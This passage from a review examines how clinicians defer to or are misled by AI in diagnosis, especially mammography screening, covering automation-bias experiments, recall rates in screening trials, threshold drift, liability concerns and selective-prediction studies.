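In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a task that laboratories normally do by eye. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour, and one common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a real AI, which was accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

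In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. In 29 others, the AI helped an expert move from the wrong side to the correct one. Harmful reversals slightly outnumbered helpful ones, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI.

The 7% figure is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so experts who were right at first and then saw a wrong prediction must have given way more than 7% of the time. But people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without the AI. There was no second unaided round to show how many.

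Researchers often measure how far advice moves a person with a quantity called the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)*

Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. The expert moved 10 of the 20 percentage points toward the AI's prediction, so the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, the expert has moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one. In the experiment, the AI's prediction influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

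When the AI was far from the truth, averaging its estimate with their own worked badly for the experts, because they could not reliably tell which of its predictions to discount. Averaging is sensible if two estimates are independent and equally good.

Under time pressure, clinicians did not wrongly reverse their answers more often, but the resulting errors were larger and the AI influenced them more. Experts with longer careers relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt surer of their unaided answers. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is weak evidence that they checked it.

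### Trust that outlasts the evidence

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether clinicians learn from experience when to trust an AI system. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician decided which of 60 imaginary patients should get a new drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered.

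In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

| Experiment and label | Patients who received the drug | Physicians' rating of the drug, 0–100 | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
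| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians reasonably believed the labels at the start, and mostly still believed them after 60 patients because their own decisions had hidden much of the evidence. In the second experiment, a typical physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to notice that these patients recovered just as often without treatment. The same thing happens in screening, where feedback is much scarcer because nobody investigates a mammogram that both the AI and the radiologist pass.

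In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often they gave the drug, so a hospital could not easily use these questions to identify the staff most likely to follow wrong advice.

These experiments show less about AI than their title suggests. The physicians had no scans, test results or patient histories to check the labels against. No group saw labels from a human colleague, and none worked without labels. A group without labels was needed because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes a chest X-ray experiment that presented advice to physicians as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate whichever source was named.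 Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to believe a colleague.

### How much harm to expect in practice

Advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than screening software should be. It was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in Dratsch's main test and 28 of 60 in the eye-tracking study. The net effect in practice depends on *m*, the share of cancers that the AI misses:

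*change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × gain on cancers the AI marks − m × loss on cancers it misses*

The table takes the loss from the eye-tracking study, 32 percentage points.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Sensitivity lost through wrong advice | Gain on marked cancers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |

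Among 10,000 women of whom 60 have cancer, this would mean about one more missed cancer if the AI misses 5% of cancers and about four more if it misses 20%.

The gain was larger in the study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, where sensitivity rose 5.5 percentage points with AI, from 81.7% to 87.2%, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This gain already accounts for any harm from the AI's mistakes on those mammograms.

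ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study, allows a rough estimate for live screening. Its radiologists found 23 cancers that the AI had not flagged, and the AI flagged 19 that both radiologists had missed. If seeing the AI's output had caused the radiologists to overlook a third of the 23, they would have missed seven or eight more cancers. They would still have found more cancers overall if the AI had persuaded them to recall more than eight of the 19 women whose cancers only it had flagged. MASAI's results are consistent with this, since its radiologists saw the AI's scores and the programme still found 29% more cancers.

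In practice, radiologists could be more likely than in the laboratory to miss a cancer that the AI has missed. Two thirds of the mammograms in the eye-tracking study showed cancer, and the readers had little experience of AI. A radiologist who sees fewer than one cancer in every 100 mammograms, and who has worked for a year with software that is nearly always right, may accept an unmarked image more readily. On the other hand, readers in a test know that their mistakes won't harm patients, so they may take less care than at work. Sánchez concludes that the research on harm from relying on AI "does not establish how large or lasting such effects are".

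The share of cancers that the AI misses can also change without warning. Hall quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, who warns that an update to the software or the X-ray machine can make the AI worse, and that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may not notice. If an update raised the share from 5% to 20%, the loss in the table would quadruple. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

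### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

The most common proposal is for clinicians to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. This should keep them from searching the image less thoroughly, because they have finished searching by the time the AI's marks appear. PRAIM's safety net works this way, although its radiologists could see the "normal" tag beforehand.

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before making their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians did. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found a much smaller difference in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one BI-RADS category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can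 mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct rating to match it in 33.9% of cases when they had already given their own.

These errors were in judging how suspicious a finding looked. Reading first may do more to prevent a reader from overlooking a tumour altogether, but the study did not test this.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The doctors scored 75% on average with ordinary resources such as medical websites. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's opinion scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The three-point difference could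 easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient than those who answered first.

Among the doctors who answered first, the AI's opinion raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, about 8% of the total. The order also affected the AI. When it received the doctor's answers first, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases, despite instructions to work independently, compared with 3% when it worked first. Software that scores mammograms avoids this problem because it never receives the reader's opinion.

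The trial does not settle whether reading first protects patients from wrong advice. The researchers did not plant any errors, and the AI was better at these cases than the unaided doctors, so anything that made the doctors rely on it more would tend to raise their scores.

### Explanations, confidence and training

Pesapane and colleagues also showed the radiologists heatmaps, coloured overlays of the areas that most influenced the AI. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong suggestions about half as often, in 17.8% of cases when they saw the AI first and 17.2% when they saw it second. But the heatmap round came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice.

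The result also calls for caution because the researchers changed the suggested category, but the heatmap may still have reflected the AI's original output. If so, a radiologist could have spotted the error because the heatmap did not match the category. When an AI makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may seem to support it. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

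Another idea is to tell readers how confident the AI is, or to show its output only when it is likely to help. Agarwal and colleagues' results support this, since their radiologists became less accurate when they saw uncertain predictions. Gommers told RSNA (2025) that her group is developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists could use it more selectively. This would not help when the AI confidently gives a tumour a low score.

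Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should set the threshold for marks so that the AI misses fewer cancers, because the readers in their study were good at dismissing false marks. But more marks would increase reading time. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Less experienced readers might also accept more of the false marks, as the novices in Dratsch's study did.

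Training clinicians to resist wrong AI advice has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan of physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group received ChatGPT's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other received it unaltered. Sánchez reports that the errors misled the trained physicians. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

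More specific practice might work better than general lessons. In the study by Warren and colleagues, readers watched a ten-minute video and then went through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision alongside the correct answer, so they at least saw what the AI's mistakes look like. Dratsch's experiment opened with ten correct suggestions, which may have led readers to believe that the AI made no mistakes.

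Any remedy that makes clinicians more sceptical of AI advice may also lead them to reject good advice. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform physicians only if it sometimes contradicts them, and that physicians don't know how to handle the contradiction. A fair test of a remedy would therefore count both the wrong advice clinicians reject and the right advice they accept.

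A programme with two readers can also show the AI's output to only one of them. In the eye-tracking study, readers without AI missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked, and readers with AI missed 61%. If two readers' misses were independent, a pair would find about 92% of these cancers with neither using AI, 82% with one using it, and 63% with both using it. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so all three figures are too high, but their order should hold. In most of PRAIM's AI-supported examinations, one of the two readers worked without AI. MASAI's low-scoring mammograms lacked this protection because each had a single reader, who could see the score.

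## The case that deferral sends too many people for further tests

A clinician who accepts an AI's false alarm sends a healthy person for further tests. Critics worry that deferral will increase these needless referrals, even if it also finds more disease.

The effect on recall has varied between live studies. Recall hardly changed in MASAI and PRAIM, but it rose by 15% in AITIC, the Spanish trial of partly automated reading, and by 22% in a German screening unit that added AI as a third reader. Recall can rise if the AI's threshold is too low, if one alarm is enough to recall a woman, or if clinicians hesitate to dismiss the AI's flags. It can also rise when a threshold that researchers chose using old images no longer suits the local equipment.

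### Low thresholds and alarms that nobody can overrule

A small change to the AI's threshold can have a large effect on the recall rate. A Danish simulation in the review by Sossavi and colleagues replaced one of two readers with AI for 257,671 examinations and tried two thresholds. With the higher threshold, the recall rate was 2.71%, almost the same as the 2.70% for ordinary double reading. Lowering the threshold by 0.14 points, on a scale that runs to 10, raised the recall rate to 3.36%. This would have led to about 1,700 more recalls and found about 100 more cancers.

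The threshold matters most when nobody can overrule the AI. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI or the first reader flagged 11.8% of women without cancer, but only 3.2% of women without cancer were recalled after arbitration. Without arbitration, the two centres would have recalled nearly four times as many healthy women.

The German simulation in which recalls almost doubled had no such step, and it was also an extreme case. The centre already recalled 13.4% of women, partly because it had to recall anyone with a lump that could be felt, and the researchers counted every flag as a recall. A Turkish simulation also let either the AI or one radiologist trigger a recall, but its recall rate was 6.1%, slightly below the 6.3% for double reading. Its researchers tuned the threshold on the same examinations they used for the test, so the results might be worse in a new group of women.

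An extra reader can raise recalls even with a consensus meeting. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* followed 15,356 women in Germany, where two radiologists read every mammogram and the AI could send further cases to the meeting. Cases for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264. The meeting dismissed more than four in five of the additional cases, but recalls still rose from 689 to 838. Ten of the 149 additional women had cancer, so the unit recalled about 14 healthy women for each extra cancer found. The AI could add cases but not remove any, so nothing offset these recalls.

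### AITIC's two readings of every woman

The AITIC study comes closest to a live test of strict deferral. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports its results for 31,301 women screened in Spain between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers applied two reading strategies to each woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the images independently. In the AI strategy, the software cleared low-risk images without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

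The table combines the trial's results with recall rates from *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software.

| Measure | Standard strategy | AI strategy | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) |
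| Images that radiologists read | 100% | 36% | −63.6% |

These rates imply about 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers detected, or roughly six extra healthy women recalled for each extra cancer found. The positive predictive value of recall stayed about the same because recalls and detected cancers rose by similar proportions.

The recall rate failed the trial's test of non-inferiority. Allegretto wrote that it passed, but the trial's abstract states the opposite. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since the interval excludes any increase smaller than 9%.

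The trial's whole increase in recalls came from ordinary digital mammograms, which made up 17,333 of the examinations. The other 13,968 used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices. With digital mammography, the AI strategy raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about 225 recalls, and found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women.

With tomosynthesis, recall and detection remained stable, while workload fell by 65.5%. The slices may help radiologists see that a suspicious shadow is only overlapping tissue, which would make the AI's false alarms easier to dismiss. Radiologists may also find more cancers themselves with tomosynthesis, leaving fewer for the AI to add. But this was a secondary analysis, and the group may have been too small to reveal a modest change in either direction.

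### What the paired design leaves uncertain

Both strategies used the same women's images, so differences between groups of women cannot explain the results. But the design also meant that no woman depended on the AI alone, because two radiologists still read her images under the standard strategy even if the software cleared them.

As in ScreenTrustCAD, cancers that only one strategy found were still diagnosed, so later interval cancers can't show how the AI strategy would have done on its own. This makes it hard to know how many cancers it would miss in ordinary use.

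ScreenPoint Medical reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and the standard strategy missed 54. In ten of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer, which suggests that these cancers were hard to see. The two counts differ by 43, but the detection rates imply a difference of about 30. The 11 may include only cancers in images that the software cleared, and not those that radiologists missed while reading with AI.

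The trial also can't show how radiologists would behave if the AI strategy replaced the standard one. During the trial, they had more images to read in total, and those in the AI strategy could rely on colleagues to read the same women's images. If they had two thirds fewer images to read and no second strategy as a backup, they might recall more women or fewer. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers clearing images without a human reader.

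### AI support as the source of the extra recalls

Clearing low-risk images without a reader can't add recalls, so the increase in AITIC must have come from the remaining third, which radiologists read with AI support.

By a rough estimate, that support may have increased recalls by 37% among the images that radiologists read under both strategies. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal. If the Spanish radiologists recalled low-risk women at the same rate under the standard strategy, those women accounted for about 245 of its 1,500 recalls, leaving about 1,255 among the other women. Under the AI strategy, radiologists recalled no low-risk women but about 1,720 of the others.

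An earlier study at the same hospital also found that recall was higher with AI. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) examined a year of screening in which both readers used AI and skipped no images. According to the review by Sossavi and colleagues, recall was 6.1%, compared with 5.4% among the same number of women whose readers had no AI. Readers with AI recalled 84 more women and found 38 more cancers. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, but the rise in recall was close to AITIC's.

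A programme could therefore let the AI clear low-risk images and hide its marks on the others. That would probably lower recall, since radiologists would read the remaining images as they do now. It would also lose most of the extra cancer detections, because clearing images without a reader doesn't find any cancers. The choice in AITIC was partly between using AI to clear images and using it to mark them, which the trial tested together.

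### Why pooled studies of triage found fewer recalls

AITIC seems to contradict the meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues, which appeared two months earlier. They compared recall with AI to recall under conventional reading, so a ratio below 1 means fewer recalls with AI. The ratio was 0.89 (interval 0.82 to 0.96) for triage and 1.12 (interval 0.90 to 1.39) for AI as an independent second reader.

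Only two of the 13 studies, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, were prospective. Two others compared live screening before and after AI was introduced, and the remaining nine were simulations on past examinations. MASAI was the only triage study in which radiologists worked with AI.

| Triage study | What the AI did | Recalls with AI / without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö, simulation | Cleared low scores | 415 / 532 | 0.78 |
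| Denmark, simulation | Cleared low scores, recalled very high ones | 2,357 / 2,898 | 0.81 |
| United States, simulation | Cleared low scores | 1,707 / 1,897 | 0.90 |
| Germany, simulation | Cleared low scores, recalled very high ones | 7,071 / 7,723 | 0.92 |
| MASAI, early results, live | Set the number of readers and supported them | 861 / 817 | 1.05 |

All four simulations found fewer recalls, but the live trial found slightly more. In the Malmö and US simulations, recalls could only fall, because the researchers removed the recalls among women with low scores and kept the radiologists' original decisions for everyone else. The Danish and German simulations could add recalls among women with the highest scores, but they also reused past decisions for women with middle scores.

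The Spanish group's preparatory work had the same limit. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes the team's simulation of autonomous triage on 15,987 examinations from 2015 and 2016, which radiologists had already read. Such a simulation can estimate how many recalls triage removes, but it can't predict how many radiologists add when they see the AI's marks, which was the source of the increase in recalls in AITIC.

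MASAI's radiologists also saw the AI's output, but their recall rate rose much less than AITIC's. One likely reason is that MASAI dropped the second reader for most women, which tends to lower recall, while AITIC kept two readers for every image that a human read. The standard strategy also recalled more women in Spain (4.8%) than in Sweden (1.9%). Sossavi and colleagues list the Spanish programme as having no consensus step, which would mean that no meeting was held to discard the additional false alarms. However, the same table is wrong about ScreenTrustCAD, so this entry may also be wrong.

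The higher ratio for AI as a second reader is largely due to one of the six studies it averages, the German simulation that counted every flag as a recall. That study has a ratio of 1.90, while an equally weighted average of the other five is about 1.01. The pooled evidence therefore does not show that replacing a reader with AI raises recall when humans still settle disagreements.

Simulated arbitration has its own weakness because no arbiter considered the women whom only the AI flagged. Sossavi and colleagues cite a later Australian study that found that reconstructing these decisions from old records understates the effect on recalls and cancers detected.

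### How triage offset GEMINI's extra recalls

The live part of GEMINI, the Scottish study, included 10,889 women. A panel of two or three senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI's 1,345 additional flags. The rest resulted in 55 extra recalls, which raised the recall rate by 11.3% and led to 11 cancer diagnoses.

The panel dismissed cases mostly because earlier mammograms showed no notable change (54%) or the marked area looked benign (30%). About one in five women recalled after the extra review had cancer, close to the centre's usual rate of 22% among recalled women.

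De Vries and colleagues then simulated a way to reduce recalls. The second reader would not see examinations that the first reader and the AI had both classified as normal. This would prevent recalls that only the second reader would have prompted in those examinations.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Recall rate | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of AI flags (live) | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
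| Extra review with a higher threshold (simulated) | +10 | +9.3% | +4% |
| No second reader if the first reader and the AI both clear (simulated) | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Live extra review and simulated triage together | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |

The figures imply about 487 recalls under routine reading. The extra review added 55, and the simulated rule would have removed about 59, none of them for women whose cancers routine screening found. The combined workflow would therefore have found 11 more cancers with about four fewer recalls, so it would have recalled about 15 fewer healthy women.

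The effect on the recall rate depended on the choice of threshold and rule. De Vries and colleagues tested ten combinations of triage and extra review on the same women with the same software. Four lowered the recall rate and six raised it, by up to 12.0%. The threshold they used in live screening also looks low. Compared with the next higher threshold, it led to 449 more reviews and ten more recalls, but only one more detected cancer.

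GEMINI provides evidence against the claim that AI must lead to over-referral, but only half of that evidence comes from live screening. Radiologists actually recalled the 55 additional women, whereas the 59 avoided recalls were simulated. A first reader who knows that nobody else will look at an examination might recall more women to be safe. The study also has no follow-up for interval cancers yet, so it can't show whether any of the women whose second reading would have been skipped had a cancer that everyone missed.

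### Thresholds that stopped fitting the equipment

A threshold that was well chosen for one set of images can perform poorly if the images change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes this problem with Google's system at two London screening services with 12 sites between them. The researchers set the thresholds on images from about 2016 and ran the system in late 2023 and early 2024, without its output affecting any woman's care.

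After about two weeks, the AI was flagging far more women than planned, so its threshold was raised to bring its recall rate to no more than two percentage points above the first reader's.

| Period | Service 1: AI / first reader | Service 2: AI / first reader |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 11.3% / 3.8% | 12.3% / 5.3% |
| After the reset | 6.7% / 4.7% | 10% / 4.7% |

The reset brought the first service to its target but left the second with a rate more than five percentage points above its first reader's. New equipment was probably part of the reason. In the older images, the AI flagged 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% for an older model by the same maker. The human readers had also changed, and flagged fewer healthy women than in 2016.

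A new threshold helped because the AI could still rank women well. But a programme can't quickly check whether it has chosen the right threshold. If it raises the threshold until recall looks normal, it may not learn until much later that the AI has begun to miss more cancers. The London services also saw large swings from week to week, which made a real shift hard to tell from chance.

GEMINI had a similar problem. The manufacturer recommended recalibrating its software before the study, but the team lacked the time and approvals to do so, and used thresholds from an earlier study at the same site. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that new software on the X-ray machine may have contributed to the increase.

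The harm from such a shift depends on the workflow. If arbiters review every disagreement, most of the extra flags add to their workload. Under decision referral, where nobody checks the AI's own recalls, the same shift would send healthy women straight for tests.

### What arbiters dismiss

Warren and colleagues tested arbitration with the same Google system by asking 22 readers, working in pairs, to settle 8,732 cases from two London centres. Replacing the second reader with AI increased the number of arbitrations by 53%. But the recall rate was 3.9%, compared with 4.2% for two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance.

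At one centre, arbiters reviewed only disagreements, and recall fell. At the other, they reviewed every case that either reader had flagged, and recall was almost unchanged, at 4.2% with AI and 4.1% without. Recall did not rise meaningfully at either centre, which is good evidence that readers don't accept whatever the AI flags.

The arbiters overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, but they also overruled it in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer. The original readers had also missed most of these cancers, of which 28 were found between screens and 52 at the next screening round. Before arbitration, the AI and first reader together had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, twice the share that two human readers flagged. After arbitration, the share fell to 8.8%, compared with 5.9% for the human pair.

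Keeping recall low therefore lost most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. But recalling all of these women would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each cancer found. Some cancers would still have been missed, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check.

Earlier mammograms help readers dismiss false alarms. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI systems both ranked among the most suspicious 5%, although the women remained free of cancer for up to six years. About 70% of the marks were on calcifications alone, which are small calcium deposits common in healthy breasts. None were on a mass with spiky edges, the most common sign among the cancers in a comparison group.

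Two radiologists rated 93% of these mammograms negative when they could compare them with earlier ones, but only 58% when they could not. They rated nearly all the others "probably benign", which in Norway is enough to send a case to a consensus meeting. The radiologists knew that none of these women had cancer, so in ordinary work they might have rated fewer of the mammograms negative.

On stored mammograms, Google's system flagged fewer women than the human readers did at first screens, but more at later screens. At first screens it flagged 7.1% of women, whereas the first reader flagged 11.8% and the final decision after consensus was to recall 8.5%. Over-referral could be worst at first screens if a reader depends on earlier images, because none exist yet. Radiologists are at a large disadvantage without them, but the software never uses them. Programmes could use a different threshold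 for first and later screens.

### Fear of a lawsuit

Clinicians may also recall women to protect themselves from lawsuits. If a radiologist dismisses an AI flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, the flag remains on record. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman seems much less likely to be sued.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge imaginary malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent damage. In another, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had correctly flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Fewer did so when the AI had missed it too.

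More than 1,300 people took part in the study, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In that article, Bernstein said that missing an abnormality that AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. He told Bettelheim that he worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to avoid blame. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

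The experiments show that radiologists have a motive to over-refer, but not that they act on it. They measured jurors' opinions about hypothetical patients, all of whom had come to serious harm. In GEMINI, senior readers in a British public health service dismissed almost all of the AI's additional flags. American radiologists, who face juries, might behave differently.

Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Screening programmes could easily supply that information. Fewer than one in 100 of GEMINI's additional flags led to a cancer diagnosis, so a reader had good reason to dismiss one.

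The order of work may also matter. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which the same team reused one of the imaginary cases. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought that a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who had reviewed it twice and made the same error. A second review might therefore reduce the pressure to refer, but it would also take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

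Many countries do not use juries in malpractice cases. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested in a randomised trial whether the American pattern extends to legal systems where court-appointed experts determine liability. The American experiments suggest that fear of lawsuits could push doctors to follow AI advice. They note that people had expected this fear to discourage doctors from doing so, especially when the advice departs from standard care.

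That pressure should be greatest in workflows such as PRAIM's safety net and GEMINI's extra review, where clinicians have to accept or reject an AI alarm. CoDoC shows them no alarm to contradict, but its score may still be in the hospital's records, and a patient's lawyer could ask for it later.

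## Do clinicians read deferred cases as well as the simulations assume?

Simulations of deferral reuse past decisions, so they assume that a clinician reads a case equally well whether or not an AI has deferred it. This may not hold, because the clinician may learn that the AI was unsure, the worklist contains harder cases and more disease, and a long run of such cases is tiring. A few experiments have measured some of these effects, mostly outside screening. People responded differently to deferred cases, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

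### How much worse clinicians could read before deferral stops helping

In the earlier example, the AI keeps 60% of cases and gets 1% of them wrong, while clinicians get 8% of the deferred cases wrong. The error rate is 4.4% for clinicians alone and 4.6% for the AI alone. The table shows what happens if clinicians read deferred cases less accurately than they would in ordinary sessions.

| Clinician error on deferred cases | Error on all cases | Result |
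|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.8% | Better than either alone |
| 9.5% | 4.4% | No better than clinicians alone |
| 10% | 4.6% | No better than the AI alone |
| 12% | 5.4% | Worse than either alone |

A rise of 1.5 percentage points is enough to cancel the gain over clinicians alone. This margin depends on coverage and on how much better the AI is on the cases it keeps:

*largest tolerable rise in error = coverage ÷ (1 − coverage) × (clinician error on kept cases − AI error on kept cases)*

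Here that is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 × (2% − 1%), or 1.5 points. If the AI kept 90% of cases with the same one-point advantage, the margin would be nine points, so a system that defers few cases can tolerate much worse reading of the deferred cases. The combined system outperforms the AI alone as long as clinicians make fewer mistakes on the deferred cases than the AI would.

The gain in sensitivity from deferral can be small. In CoDoC's test on English mammograms, deferral raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 68.3%, or about three more cancers detected out of 414. If readers had missed four more cancers because of how they received the cases, sensitivity would have fallen below that of double reading, though deferral would still have avoided about 200 false alarms.

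### A direct test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. The three common causes of acute respiratory failure are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions for each patient.

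Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, an AI estimated how likely each cause was. One randomly chosen group saw every estimate. For the other group, the software withheld the estimates that were mostly wrong and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message implied nothing about whether the patient had the condition.

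The table covers only the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong, and on which it deferred for the second group.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments they missed | Unneeded treatments they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's estimate, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, clinicians gave unneeded treatment about as often as they did without AI, so deferral removed the harm from false alarms. But they missed needed treatments as often as clinicians who saw the wrong estimates. The deferral message seems to have made them less likely to treat, although it was meant to be neutral.

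The share of wrong decisions rose from 38% without AI to 45% with deferral, an increase of about 18%. The same proportional increase would take the error rate in the worked example from 8% to almost 9.5%, which is the break-even point. This match is a coincidence. The overall fall in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments is less likely to be. Tiredness or boredom may have contributed to that rise, because every clinician treated the patients without AI first.

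Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, despite the check, or the estimates that remained visible may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. The second explanation would not apply to a mammogram, where the only question is whether the woman may have cancer, but it could apply to software that looks for several diseases on one chest X-ray.

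Familiarity with AI may help clinicians read deferred cases. Those who had never used AI tools at work missed 13 percentage points more of the needed treatments under deferral than without AI, while those who had used them missed two points more. The second group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

### What to tell a person about a deferred case

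An earlier experiment found that telling people an AI has deferred to them can improve their accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 lay people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Dvijotham and Cemgil worked on both this study and CoDoC.

Each person saw 80photographs, all of which the AI had deferred on. The researchers chose them so that the AI's own answer was right for half. Each photograph came with a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's answer, both, or neither. The table shows the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. The approximate figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.

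| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not know its answer. Bondi and colleagues think that being told about the deferral warned people that the photograph was difficult and made them concentrate. When people were not told, a wrong answer from the AI lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a correct one raised it by 5.1. People already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, so its correct answers could not improve accuracy as much.

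The results also raise doubt about whether people can compensate for the AI's errors. When people could not see the AI's answer, they correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs that the AI got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

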